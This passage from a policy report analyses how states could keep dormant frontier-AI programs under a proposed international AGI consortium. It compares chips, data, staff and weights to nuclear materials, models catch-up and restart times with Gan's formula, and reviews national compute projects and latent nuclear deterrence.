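Leicht opposes cheaper versions, including the "fast follower", a developer that stays a few months behind the leaders. If the United States locked up its best models, a follower would have nothing visible to copy and would fall further behind. If it didn't, buying American models would be the better deal. This argument is weaker for the emergency that Ward-Jackson and McBride describe, an interruption in which even an inferior model keeps hospitals and ministries running, and Leicht concedes that followers are useful where the frontier doesn't matter. But the argument applies more strongly to a consortium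 like MAGIC, the strict design described earlier, which would vet its results before releasing them to anyone outside, and a member with only a good-enough reserve would not know how far behind it was.

The essay leaves open whether the $500 billion project is a plan or a demonstration that no government will ever pay for such a project. Reed reports in the introduction to a later interview that Leicht thinks the middle powers should band together and build.

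### Seven ingredients and their nuclear counterparts

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares AI training to uranium enrichment, with chips corresponding to centrifuges and data centers to enrichment plants. By extension, data would be the natural uranium and model weights the enriched uranium. The other comparisons in the table are inferences from the nuclear record, and some are loose.

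| Ingredient | Civil reason to keep it | Nearest nuclear counterpart | Leicht's estimate over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | Cloud services, science, industrial AI | Centrifuges and enrichment plants | $275–300 billion, plus $25 billion for rented chips and existing supercomputers |
| Power | Electricity for industry and homes | Power supply of an enrichment plant | $13 billion, mostly for the grid and new generation |
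| Researchers and engineers | AI companies and universities | Nuclear physicists and engineers | $65 billion |
| Training know-how | Building smaller or specialized models | Experience in designing warheads and working plutonium | $25 billion to buy existing AI companies; otherwise part of the pay bill |
| Data | Automation, public services, local languages | Natural uranium | No separate figure |
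| Existing model weights | Running and adapting today's models | Low-enriched uranium | $3 billion for the use of foreign AI agents |
| Access to chip manufacture | Semiconductor exports | Centrifuge factories | None; the project would buy its chips |

### Chips, data centers and power

A frontier developer needs chips for more than the final training run. It also uses them to test new methods, give finished models further training, and run the AI agents that write much of its code. Leicht therefore thinks the figure of a few million dollars quoted for some Chinese training runs is wildly misleading.

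*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a survey of national strategies by the London think tank Chatham House, recommends four approaches, including hedging, by which it means using AI from several countries. Governments can justify data centers on civilian grounds. Their stated reasons for building at home include economic growth, better public services and models that handle local languages. According to Chatham House, only the United States and China seek to dominate the frontier.

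Japan's FRONTia project shows how much a state can assemble for such reasons. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) started it to develop AI models for robots, and Noetra, a company with 44 corporate and institutional investors, leads the work. Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project* puts METI's aid at 387.3 billion yen. The market research firm IDC (2026) treats that sum as the first year's share of a one-trillion-yen commitment.

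Noetra plans a data center with about 27,500 Rubin chips, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell. Construction is expected to start in April 2027 and operations in June 2028, according to Honda's joint press release *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model*. Nvidia (2026) lists the data center's power as 140 megawatts. Leicht's project would need about forty times as much power.

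The official case for FRONTia is industrial. METI (2026) reports that speakers at the July 2026 launch discussed Japan's labor shortage and that the ministry set out a plan for 10 million robots by 2040. Prime Minister Takaichi listed defense among the industries that would benefit and said that reliance on foreign AI had caused problems for domestic development. None of this amounts to hedging against a consortium, which does not yet exist. Still, if Japan joined one in 2029, it would bring a year-old national data center.

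South Korea has put more emphasis on general-purpose models. It set aside a record 9.9 trillion won ($6.7 billion) for AI in 2026, nearly triple the previous year's budget (MLex, *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development*, 2025). The target is 260,000 advanced chips, but most would belong to companies. Nvidia (2025) attributes just over 50,000 to the government's program and about as many to Samsung.

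In the first of two state purchases, South Korea bought 13,000 AI chips for about 1.46 trillion won, according to the OECD's entry on the *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026). The second, which the ministry announced in June 2026, covers 9,704 newer chips for 2.08 trillion won, according to MLex's *Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS, Elice selected for South Korea's $1.4 bln GPU* (2026). About a third of the newer chips will go to the cloud companies' own commercial services, according to Digital Today, a Korean news site. The rest will support national models and research.

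South Korea also funds a competition among domestic teams to build a national model. Han and Kim (2026) report in the newspaper Edaily that in August 2026, after the second round, the government was considering a reorganization around "frontier AI" because it saw limits to spreading its money over several teams. That would bring the country closer to Leicht's kind of program, although the state has fewer than 23,000 chips, counting the same two purchases.

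The European Union's plans are larger and less certain. In July 2026 its supercomputing body invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", very large AI data centers that should begin operating within 18 months of their selection in early 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives minimums of 75,000 chips for four of the sites and 100,000 for the other three, but E&E News' *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* gives the same numbers as maximums, with minimums of 25,000 and 40,000. The seven sites would therefore have at least 220,000 chips by E&E News' figures and at least 600,000 by Open Future's, or between 7 and 20 percent of what Leicht thinks a frontier project needs.

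Most of the money for the EU's AI gigafactories is not yet committed. The headline figure is €30 billion, of which up to €10 billion would be public. The EU has committed only €1 billion, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), and another €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget. EuroHPC JU (2026) has moved one of the two bidding deadlines to February 2027 to give member states time to finish their budgets. The other has been postponed twice and is now December 30, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026).

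Public bodies would support the gigafactories by promising to buy computing time, and operators may let large foreign cloud companies use much of the remaining capacity. Open Future points out that the services those companies sell from the sites may escape the EU's sovereignty conditions. A government counting its reserve would have to check how much would be available in an emergency, as with Japan's privately owned plutonium in Europe.

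Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) goes beyond working data centers and suggests that middle powers buy and maintain joint inventories of advanced chips. A stockpile would be the closest thing in AI to a store of plutonium. It would also be the hardest asset to justify commercially, because unused chips lose value. Ward-Jackson and McBride avoid this problem by insisting that their reserve would be in use during peacetime.

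### People and know-how

Leicht's project would employ few people for its cost: about seven founders, 150 senior researchers and 3,000 technical staff. Researchers decide which ideas to test, while engineers keep thousands of chips working together and repair a run when it goes wrong. Many people can do this on a small scale, but few know what works in the largest models, and leading companies don't publish most of that knowledge.

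People take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. Leicht calls hiring from frontier labs a form of "somewhat legal industrial espionage" and considers it vital because it spares a newcomer from starting from scratch. This source of knowledge may not last, because the labs increasingly keep their teams apart and use AI agents for work that once required sharing secrets with more colleagues.

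A national program can at least keep a working team available. Noetra has borrowed engineers from its investors, including SoftBank, and from the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks, whose chief executive, Daisuke Okanohara, will lead model development (Preferred Networks, 2026). If the project ended, its staff could return to their employers with the experience of having built a large model together. A government that wanted a reserve would only need to keep track of them while their employers paid them.

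An AGI consortium would make know-how harder for its members to keep, because it would be the only place to do frontier work and would probably attract the best researchers from every member. MAGIC's ban on similar work by its former scientists would also block the hiring that Leicht relies on. Researchers who stayed at home would know how to train models below the legal limit but would lack practice above it, much as Japan's physicists know the relevant science but have no practice in designing warheads.

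### Data and earlier models

Language models learn from text and code, and governments have ordinary reasons to collect more of both. The EU is offering up to €12.5 million for a European service that supplies web data in line with EU law, according to ERA Portal Austria (2026). Japan has concentrated on industrial data. METI says that GENIAC, its support program for AI developers, also supplies them with computing resources. The ministry regards factory records as a national advantage, and its minister has suggested learning from the sensors and cameras at the wrecked Fukushima reactors. Such records should be valuable for robots, but they would probably matter less for AGI than text, code and problems whose answers a computer can check.

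Keeping the weights of earlier models would let a program resume without training from scratch. Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade goes into reaching the first few percent of enrichment, so low-enriched uranium is a useful head start. Similarly, a developer that begins with a strong open-weight model skips a great deal of training, though the amount depends on what it wants to add. Noetra plans to share its weights with other Japanese developers, so many organizations would have this head start.

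Weights also have a use with no nuclear counterpart, because AI models can help build their successors. Leicht expects AI agents to outnumber people at frontier developers by 2027. A new program would have no agents of its own and would have to rent them, and Anthropic already restricts the use of its best models for frontier development. Inside a consortium, access to agents could become the largest gap between the official project and a dormant program. The official project would work with the strongest agents in the world, while the dormant program would have only those it had kept from before the treaty or could run under the treaty's terms.

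### Access to chip factories

If Washington blocked exports of Nvidia chips, no other country could easily replace them, but the United States couldn't make them alone. Brookings observes that the American industry needs lithography machines, wafers, memory and other equipment from Europe, Japan and South Korea. Leicht proposes threatening to withhold these supplies if Washington refuses to sell chips to the project. Brookings argues against using them as leverage, because that would invite a confrontation that middle powers should want to avoid.

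A strong position in chip manufacturing would help a dormant program more with bargaining than with building computing capacity. The Netherlands could make an embargo painful for everyone, but its lithography machines would not give it a working data center. Japan and South Korea are somewhat better placed because the Japanese start-up Rapidus and South Korea's Samsung could support some regional chip production. Brookings does not expect such measures to close the gap in frontier compute.

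### What a training threshold would leave legal

The designs for an AGI consortium forbid training runs above a certain number of operations. Members would keep nearly everything in the table, but what they could do with it depends heavily on the exact limit.

Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter (each of the numbers that make up the weights) and each token, a token being a word or part of a word. A model with a trillion parameters that learned from 15 trillion tokens would therefore need

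6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is 90 times MAGIC's limit of 10^24 FLOP, but less than a tenth of the 10^27 in Forethought's draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the compute needed to train them, but even a model that used a thirtieth of its parameters would exceed MAGIC's limit. Nvidia expects Noetra's site to train models of about a trillion parameters as it expands. Japan would have to shrink that project or shut it down under MAGIC, but could probably carry on as planned under the Forethought draft.

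Both treaty designs would allow the chips themselves. Running at full speed, Noetra's 27,500 Rubin chips could pass MAGIC's limit in about ten hours and Forethought's in about fourteen months, even if each chip were only as fast as an H100. Rubin chips are several times faster, so the actual times would be shorter. A data center that Japan built for robots could therefore give it the means to break either treaty.

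Power, data, national research staff and chip factories would also be unrestricted. Keeping know-how would be legal, but it would weaken because some problems appear only in the largest training runs, when thousands of chips have to work together for months and some fail every day. The Forethought draft would let engineers practice on much larger models than MAGIC would.

A treaty limit on new training runs doesn't by itself require anyone to delete existing weights, so members could presumably keep those they had. The treaty would need to settle whether the operations from successive training runs on the same model count toward a single total. If they didn't, a state could train a model to just under the limit, then keep training it in further runs that each stay under the limit.

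The Non-Proliferation Treaty's prohibition applies at a later stage, the weapon, so Japan can own plutonium. A training threshold would prohibit the stage that corresponds to enrichment. A member that complied would have something like an enrichment plant doing harmless work and no stored weapons material, so in that respect it would be further from the forbidden product than Japan is. But a trained model needs no warhead or missile, so a state that broke the limit would have fewer steps left after training.

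### Whether chips can stand in for plutonium

The obvious objection to the nuclear comparison is that AI development doesn't depend on a single scarce material. A state can't make a bomb without fissile material, however good its physicists are. AI developers need several inputs and can partly make up for a shortage of one with more of another.

Supporters of the comparison reply that advanced chips are the equivalent of fissile material. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends that governments treat chips as they treat enriched uranium, because compute is physical and largely determines what a model can do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that chips and fissile material are both expensive, countable, useful for civil and military purposes, and produced by concentrated supply chains.

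*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses the nuclear comparison to design a treaty. Its "Secure Chips Agreement" would forbid the export of large quantities of advanced chips to states that did not comply with an international agency's safeguards. Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it would do little to reduce the capacity of members in good standing, which could keep buying chips.

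The reply is right that chips are the best thing to count, but they are a poor match for plutonium because there is no set number a state needs. The IAEA assumes that a first weapon takes about eight kilograms of plutonium. A state with half as many chips as another can often train the same model by taking twice as long, and better algorithms keep reducing the number of operations required. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* likens chips to centrifuges in this respect. Both affect how quickly a state can produce something dangerous, and both can be reused.

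Advanced chips also have far more legitimate users than separated plutonium, which is rare enough outside weapons programs that Japan's stock attracts comment every year. The world has millions of these chips, nearly all of them doing commercial work, and they emit no radiation for border guards to detect. A country would therefore raise little suspicion by having some.

Model weights are a harder problem. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. A thief who copies a bomb design still needs plutonium, but one who copies a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it, which is far fewer than it took to train. A state could therefore acquire a frontier model without most of the ingredients in the table, by stealing the weights or using published ones.

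The last few years have also shown that chips alone are not enough. Elon Musk's xAI built one of the world's largest clusters and, according to Leicht, was renting it to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month by mid-2026. Leicht adds that Meta, which also has many chips, was still struggling to keep up with the leaders. Two members of a consortium could own the same number of chips and be years apart in what they could build if only one had engineers who had trained a frontier model.

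## How fast a dormant program could restart

The time a state would need to turn a dormant capability into a working one depends on where it starts and what counts as finished. Nuclear inspectors and diplomats have official conventions for both, but AI has none. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 open research questions, including how long an actor would need to make its own chips, build a data center or reach a given level of capability. The closest thing to an answer is a formula from November 2026, which covers a simpler case than an AGI consortium.

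### The IAEA's yardsticks

The IAEA has to decide how often to visit each nuclear plant. If inspectors come too rarely, a state could divert material and turn it into weapon parts between visits. The agency therefore bases its planning on an amount of material and the time a state would need to turn it into weapon parts.

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the IAEA can no longer rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive. The agency's *Safeguards Glossary* sets it at 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, at 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, 1 to 3 weeks for most other separated forms, 1 to 3 months for material still inside spent fuel,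 and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium.

By this measure, Japan's separated plutonium could be made into weapon parts in a few weeks. But the estimates assume that the state has already built every facility it needs, rehearsed the work, and made and tested the rest of the weapon. They also leave out transport and final assembly. Japan is not known to have done any of this preparation, which is one reason estimates of how long it would need vary so widely. Inspectors can use conversion time to judge how quickly they would have to notice a diversion in the worst case, but not to predict when a bomb would be ready.

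People also often misread the significant quantity, which is a target for inspections and not the minimum needed for a bomb (Moore 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses a smaller figure for plutonium. If the IAEA halved its own figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money, so any change would become a political dispute. An AGI consortium would probably have the same trouble with its limit on training runs. Hausenloy and colleagues want to lower their limit as algorithms improve, and each reduction would give inspectors more data centers to watch.

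### Iran and the one-year standard

The diplomats who negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used a different measure, breakout time. The White House defined it as the time Iran would need to acquire enough fissile material for one weapon, and estimated that before the deal this was two to three months. By January 2016 Iran had shipped 25,000 pounds of enriched uranium abroad and removed two thirds of its centrifuges. According to the White House's *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon*, breakout would then have taken 12 months or more. The deal was meant to keep it at a year or longer for at least a decade.

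The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the next year. By March 2022 an American official thought that Iran needed as little as one week, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated "probably less than one week". In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. American and Iranian officials have said this year that Iran has not resumed enrichment.

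Iran's breakout time fell from a year to a week, but the time it needed to produce a weapon fell much less, if at all. When the negotiations ended in 2015, American intelligence agencies thought that Iran would need about a year for all the steps other than enriching uranium. It could carry out those steps while it was still enriching, so a weapon was about a year away under the deal. In April 2022 a State Department official still estimated about a year for those steps, because of gaps in Iran's knowledge. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American military officer, told Congress in March 2023 that Iran would need several months to produce a weapon, but did not explain his assumptions.

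Diplomats preferred breakout time because it was unclassified and let them quantify their goals. They could negotiate over the number of centrifuges and the size of a uranium stockpile, whereas weapons design can take place in an ordinary laboratory. But the measure assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, and the American government thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), a study of Iran in the Texas National Security Review, treats latency as a spectrum rather than a single number.

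Breakout time could also shrink without any violation, because the deal's limits expired in stages. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculated that a fully compliant Iran's breakout time would have been about 10 weeks from year 13 and less than 3 weeks by year 16.

### A formula for catching up

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, asks a similar question about AI. If the leading country halts its program and a rival carries on, how long does the leader stay ahead? Gan calls this the catch-up time.

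The rival gains on the leader in two ways. It does its own research, which adds a fixed amount of capability each month, written a. It also learns from the leader through diffusion, the spread of methods and knowledge, which closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, written δ. If the gap is G, the rival closes it at a speed of

a + δG.

The second term gets smaller as the rival catches up, because there is less left to learn. Working out when the gap reaches zero gives the catch-up time:

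T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a).

In Gan's main example, the rival is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up. Let one unit be the progress the leader made in a month before it stopped, so the gap is 6 units. If the rival had been keeping pace, its total speed was also one unit a month, so a + 6δ = 1. A catch-up time of 12 months then requires a ≈ 0.20 and δ ≈ 0.133. The rival was therefore getting only a fifth of its progress from its own research and the rest from the leader.

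After the leader stops, the rival closes about 4.1 of the 6 units in the first six months. The remaining 1.9 units take another six months because the rival increasingly has to rely on its own research. A rival that had kept pace entirely through its own research would have caught up in six months. A rival that depends on the leader therefore takes longer to overtake it, even if the two were moving at the same speed before the leader stopped.

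Gan takes the starting figures from *How to pace the US frontier*, a US regulatory proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The proposal suggests a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of roughly a year. That lead is realistic for the United States and China. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts it at about seven months, and in April the researcher Kyle Chan told a US House committee that China's best models were several months or more behind. The one-year catch-up time is an untested judgment, because no leader has ever stopped. With that catch-up time, the formula implies that the rival gets 94 percent of its progress from diffusion if the lead is four months and 58 percent if it is eight. Gan calls the calibration illustrative, and the results are not forecasts for any real country.

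### Why a pause gets shorter-lived

The simple formula holds the rival's research speed constant. In Gan's full model, it rises because better AI models speed up research and countries keep adding compute. Compute doubles every six months in the model, so it quadruples in a year. Gan assumes diminishing returns, so quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research at a given level of capability.

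Suppose both countries agree to pause. Their models stop improving, so the gap between them stays the same, but they keep building data centers. If the rival secretly restarts on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it restarts after a year, it needs 8.61 months, and after two years it needs 5.74.

The simple formula shows why. Diffusion works as before, but the rival's own research is twice as fast after one year and four times as fast after two. In the example above, doubling *a* reduces the catch-up time from 12 months to about 8.2, and quadrupling it reduces the time to about 5.1, both close to the full model's results.

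An agreement that gave its members a fixed period to detect cheating would therefore become less safe each year. Gan gives the example of a country that restarts secretly at month 12. If the others discovered this ten months later, they would meet a one-year standard like the one for Iran, but the country would already have overtaken them.

The result depends heavily on how similar the two countries are. A rival six months behind but with as much compute as the leader, and no need for diffusion, would catch up in 4.4 months even at the start. The assumed growth in compute also matters, and it is somewhat faster than the 3.3 times a year that Stanford HAI reports for global capacity. On the other hand, the result barely changes if AI progress is slower overall. Gan's main scenario takes 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists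 in every field. If this takes 36 months instead, the catch-up time after a two-year pause is 5.80 months. (Gan goes on to use these times in a game about monitoring and compliance.)

### A consortium that keeps moving

An AGI consortium might halt for long periods, but its purpose is to develop AI while its members hold back. This report extends the model to that case below, building on Gan's equation for a leader that moves at a steady speed.

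Let the consortium advance at a constant speed v. A member's dormant program complies with the treaty and does no frontier research, so a = 0. It still learns from the consortium's publications, its released models and perhaps its former staff. The gap G now measures how far the program's knowledge lags behind. It grows by v each month and shrinks by δG, so it settles at the level where these are equal:

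G = v/δ.

The consortium covers a gap of this size in 1/δ months. In Gan's full model, δ is 10.6 percent a month, which gives a lag of about 9.4 months. The simple formula's δ of 13.3 percent would give 7.5 months. A dormant program would therefore eventually stop falling further behind, even if it did no frontier work for decades. It would still have to use the knowledge to train a model, so we should add at least the length of a training run.

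This rather comforting result depends on knowledge continuing to leak at today's rate, and secrecy would slow the leaks. The table is also based on the assumption that the program starts level with the consortium.

| Share of the gap that diffusion closes each month | Lag after five years | Where the lag settles |
|---|---|---|
| 10.6 percent (Gan's full model) | 9 months | 9.4 months |
| 5.3 percent | 18 months | 19 months |
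| 1 percent | 45 months | 100 months |
| None | 60 months | It grows without limit |

MAGIC would be near the bottom of the table because its strict secrecy would leave members knowing little more about frontier AI than when they joined. Forethought's draft treaty would probably be nearer the top, because its project would sell AI services around the world and other developers could learn from them. A state that wanted to keep a dormant program useful would therefore have reason to argue for openness, even if it thought publishing research was unsafe.

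The same lag in months can also mean very different gaps in capability. If the consortium doubled its speed, the program would still settle 9.4 months behind, but those months would contain twice as much progress. In Gan's scenario, AI progress speeds up sharply toward the end, and the second half of the distance takes only about 3 of the 18 months. Nine months before the end, the leader has covered less than a fifth of the distance, so a program nine months behind at the finish would lack most of the consortium's capabilities.

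### Reaching a level or reaching the frontier

How long a restarted program would take to catch up depends heavily on whether the target is a fixed level of capability, such as the consortium's level on the day of the restart, or the consortium itself, which would have advanced in the meantime.

If the program restarts 9.4 months behind the consortium and does its own research at half the consortium's speed, in the extended model it takes about seven months to reach the level the consortium had on the day of the restart. It never catches up, and ends up about 4.7 months behind. To overtake the consortium, it would have to do research faster. At twice the consortium's speed it would draw level in six and a half months, but one member's reserve seems unlikely to outperform a project that had most of the world's best researchers and compute.

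Gan's own rival is much weaker than this. At the same capability, its research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's speed, which the leader could match with 1.7 percent of its compute, so it looks more like a middle-sized country than like China. If such a country restarted against a consortium that was still advancing, its lag would shrink only from 9.4 months to 8.2.

The right measure depends on what people fear. Ward-Jackson and McBride want Europe to have a "good enough" model in an emergency, and the time to reach a fixed level is sufficient for that purpose. It is also the right measure for many safety risks, because a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would be dangerous even if the consortium had a better one. A member that fears domination by a rival needs to know how long it would take to reach the frontier, and most members could not reach it while the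 consortium kept going.

A cautious consortium would be easier to overtake. MAGIC would stay at roughly GPT-4's level until its researchers could build provably safe models. That might take years, and meanwhile members would be like the rival in Gan's pause scenario, needing less time to overtake MAGIC as they added chips. Gan finds that a leader needs to devote only about 0.86 percent of its compute to capability research to stay ahead of the calibrated rival. At that minimum, however, its lead shrinks to almost nothing and it has no time to respond to a surprise.

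### What a dormant program loses

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that the world could, in a sense, uninvent nuclear weapons. The American weapons designers they interviewed relied on judgment learned over many years from older colleagues. If the work stopped and nobody trained successors, much of that skill would be lost even if the documents survived, and a later program would have to reinvent it.

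Iran's experience suggests that this takes a long time. State Department officials said that a return to the limits of the 2015 deal would have lengthened Iran's breakout time, but not back to a full year. According to the Congressional Research Service, this was because Iran had learned from running more sophisticated centrifuges. Iran could have given up its machines and uranium, but not that experience. The two cases are compatible if a program keeps its skill for decades when its skilled people stay and loses it much sooner when they leave.

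Staff at US companies have trained frontier models, and much of their experience would survive the signing of an AI treaty. A treaty member that had trained only smaller models would have little such experience to preserve. No frontier developer has yet stood idle for years and then restarted, so nobody knows how fast its staff would lose their skills. Because methods change quickly, those skills might become obsolete before anyone forgot them.

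People may also leave. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that few researchers can advance the frontier. The consortium would want to hire them. Leicht's plan for a frontier project has only about 150 senior researchers, so a dormant program of that size could lose much of its ability if a few dozen resigned.

Chips lose value fairly slowly. The amount of computing that a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). After five years in storage, a chip would offer about a quarter of the performance per dollar of a new one. It would be a poor investment, but it would still work, and better algorithms would let it do more than it could when it was new.

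### What grows in the meantime

Training methods improve much faster than chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), or about 25-fold over the same two years. A country that stored 10,000 chips in 2022 could therefore have trained that model with a tenth of them in 2024, but it would have been much further from the frontier than before.

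Estimates of the rate of progress vary widely, and the differences compound over years of dormancy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2x to 6x a year, and Barnett gives 3x to 60x. Today, 100,000 H100s could reach the training limit in Forethought's draft treaty in about four months. After three years of progress at 2x a year, 12,500 H100s could train an equally capable model in the same time. At 3x a year it would take about 3,700, and at 6x fewer than 500. South Korea's government has bought nearly 23,000 chips, so it could train such a model after three years even at the slowest of these rates.

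One direct way to measure progress, used in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), is to look for later models that match an earlier one with less training compute. But such comparisons mix the effects of better methods with those of larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch to transformers, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help large models much more than small ones.

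Under a low training limit, a dormant program's engineers would therefore see less benefit from new methods than the published rates suggest. Progress outside the consortium might also slow, since much of it seems to have come from training ever larger models, which the treaty would forbid. But if the program restarted on a large cluster, it could use every method it knew of that works at scale. I would treat the slower estimates as the safer guide for the dormant years and expect a jump after the restart.

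Growth in total compute also reduces the share that a late starter needs. Gan's earlier paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), considers a lab that follows the leader's path a year late. The leader used half of its compute for capability research. Because total compute has since quadrupled, the latecomer can repeat that research with an eighth of its own. A government could perhaps divert an eighth of its country's chips without much disruption, but taking half would be hard to hide from the people who used them.

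AI that does AI research would probably change restart times more than anything else. In Gan's scenario, the same compute produces research ten times as fast at the end as at the beginning because the models have improved. Whether a dormant program benefited would depend on which models it could use. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can then run on a single small cluster. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A member that had kept a model capable of research could use it to improve its methods throughout the dormant period without starting a forbidden training run. If the consortium alone had such models, its lead would be much harder to close.

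A restarted program could also start using its model almost as soon as training ended, although armies and companies would take longer to use it well. Iran's enemies could count on Iran needing months of further work after a breakout, so catch-up time leaves other members less margin than breakout time left those enemies.

### Building a data center

A program that lacked a large enough data center would have to build one. Finke, using figures from Epoch AI, reports that the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site allows 12 months, and that the fastest any frontier data center has been built so far is about four months. Government projects tend to be slower. Japan's Noetra site, though much smaller, should take about 14 months from the start of construction to operation, and the European Union allows its gigafactories 18 months after selection.

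These times assume that the builder can get chips. If the other members responded to a restart with an embargo, as MAGIC's would, a country without its own stock might never get enough chips to fill the building. That gives governments a reason to buy early. Barnett expects that states might stockpile compute before a ban for this purpose.

A state whose companies own many chips may be able to restart its program without building anything. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that what matters is how much compute a country concentrates in a single project. It estimated, in figures that are now out of date, that Google, probably the company with the most compute, had only about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had barely 1 percent. A government that took over its companies' data centers could assemble a large project faster than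 it could build one. But it would have to deal with angry customers and owners, and with chips scattered across sites that weren't designed to work together.

A member with a working data center, an experienced team and the weights of a good model could probably begin a training run within weeks of deciding to, and would reach a fairly recent level of capability some months later. A member that had to build a data center first would need a year or more, even if nobody stopped it.

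Finke recommends that members of an agreement to limit AI give four months' notice before withdrawing, a month more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. The figure is based on the fastest construction time for a frontier data center, so that members could leave in time to stay ahead of a country outside the agreement that began to build one. The same notice period would give much less protection against a member with a dormant program, which would already have its data center. It could use the four months to recall its engineers, pool its chips and test its software, then start training the day the notice period ended.

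## What latent capacity gains a state and what it provokes

A member that could start training on the day its withdrawal notice expired might benefit from that ability without ever using it, because the other members would have a reason to treat it well. They would also have a reason to cripple its program while it was still idle. Latent nuclear states have faced both reactions, and political scientists disagree about which to expect.

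### Threats with a weapon nobody has built

In March 1977 General Ivan Kukoč, a senior Yugoslav commander, warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. He said that whether Yugoslavia started to make a bomb depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". The country had no bomb, but it had reactors and a small reprocessing plant near Belgrade.

Fuhrmann (2024), in *Influence Without Arms*, calls this strategy latent nuclear deterrence. The chapter *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* explains how it could work. To deter an attack, a state needs some way to hurt the attacker and some chance that it will do so. The attacker must also believe that it will escape punishment if it does not attack.

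The mildest threat is deterrence by proliferation, in which a state threatens only to acquire nuclear weapons. Acquiring them would punish other governments because a nuclear-armed state is much harder to invade or bully, and because every new arsenal adds to the risk of an accident. A state can also make this threat to a friendly government. Fuhrmann (2025) recounts in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* that Spain gave Secretary of State Henry Kissinger a study in 1973 showing that it could build a bomb quickly. Fuhrmann takes this to mean that Spain wanted more American protection.

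In deterrence by delayed attack, the state threatens to finish a bomb during a war and then use it. This threat is somewhat plausible because governments tend to consider using nuclear weapons only after a war has gone badly for some time. President Nixon's nuclear alert over Vietnam, for example, came about four years after the first American combat troops arrived.

Deterrence by doubt relies on rivals suspecting that the state already has a bomb. In 1991, General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the American-led coalition against Iraq, feared that Saddam Hussein might have a nuclear device, but the coalition still launched its ground war that February. Iraq had no device, though it had begun a crash program after invading Kuwait and hoped to finish a weapon by April.

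### Why such threats fail, and what helps

An attacker may win before a latent nuclear state can build a weapon. Germany and the Soviet Union took Poland in little more than a month in 1939, and Fuhrmann doubts that any non-nuclear state could build a bomb in the few days such an invasion would leave it. In a slower conflict, the attacker has time to bomb the program, impose sanctions or offer the state incentives to stop. Leaders also tend to discount delayed punishment, especially if it will fall on a successor.

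Carrying out the threat would also hurt the state that made it. A bomb program is expensive, brings sanctions and strains alliances, and a state can carry out the threat only once. Nobody expects it to do so over something small. When Russian military aircraft briefly entered Japanese airspace in January 2006, Japan scrambled its fighters, but it was unlikely to build a bomb in response.

At worst, the threat provokes an attack. A rival that expects the state to build a bomb may strike first, or build one itself. Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps found 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered attacking another state's nuclear plants. Most decided against it, and Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, calls attacks relatively rare.

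Fuhrmann thinks a latent state can reduce these problems but not remove them. To reduce them, the state needs a working enrichment or reprocessing plant, a vital interest at stake, and what he calls nuclear restraint.

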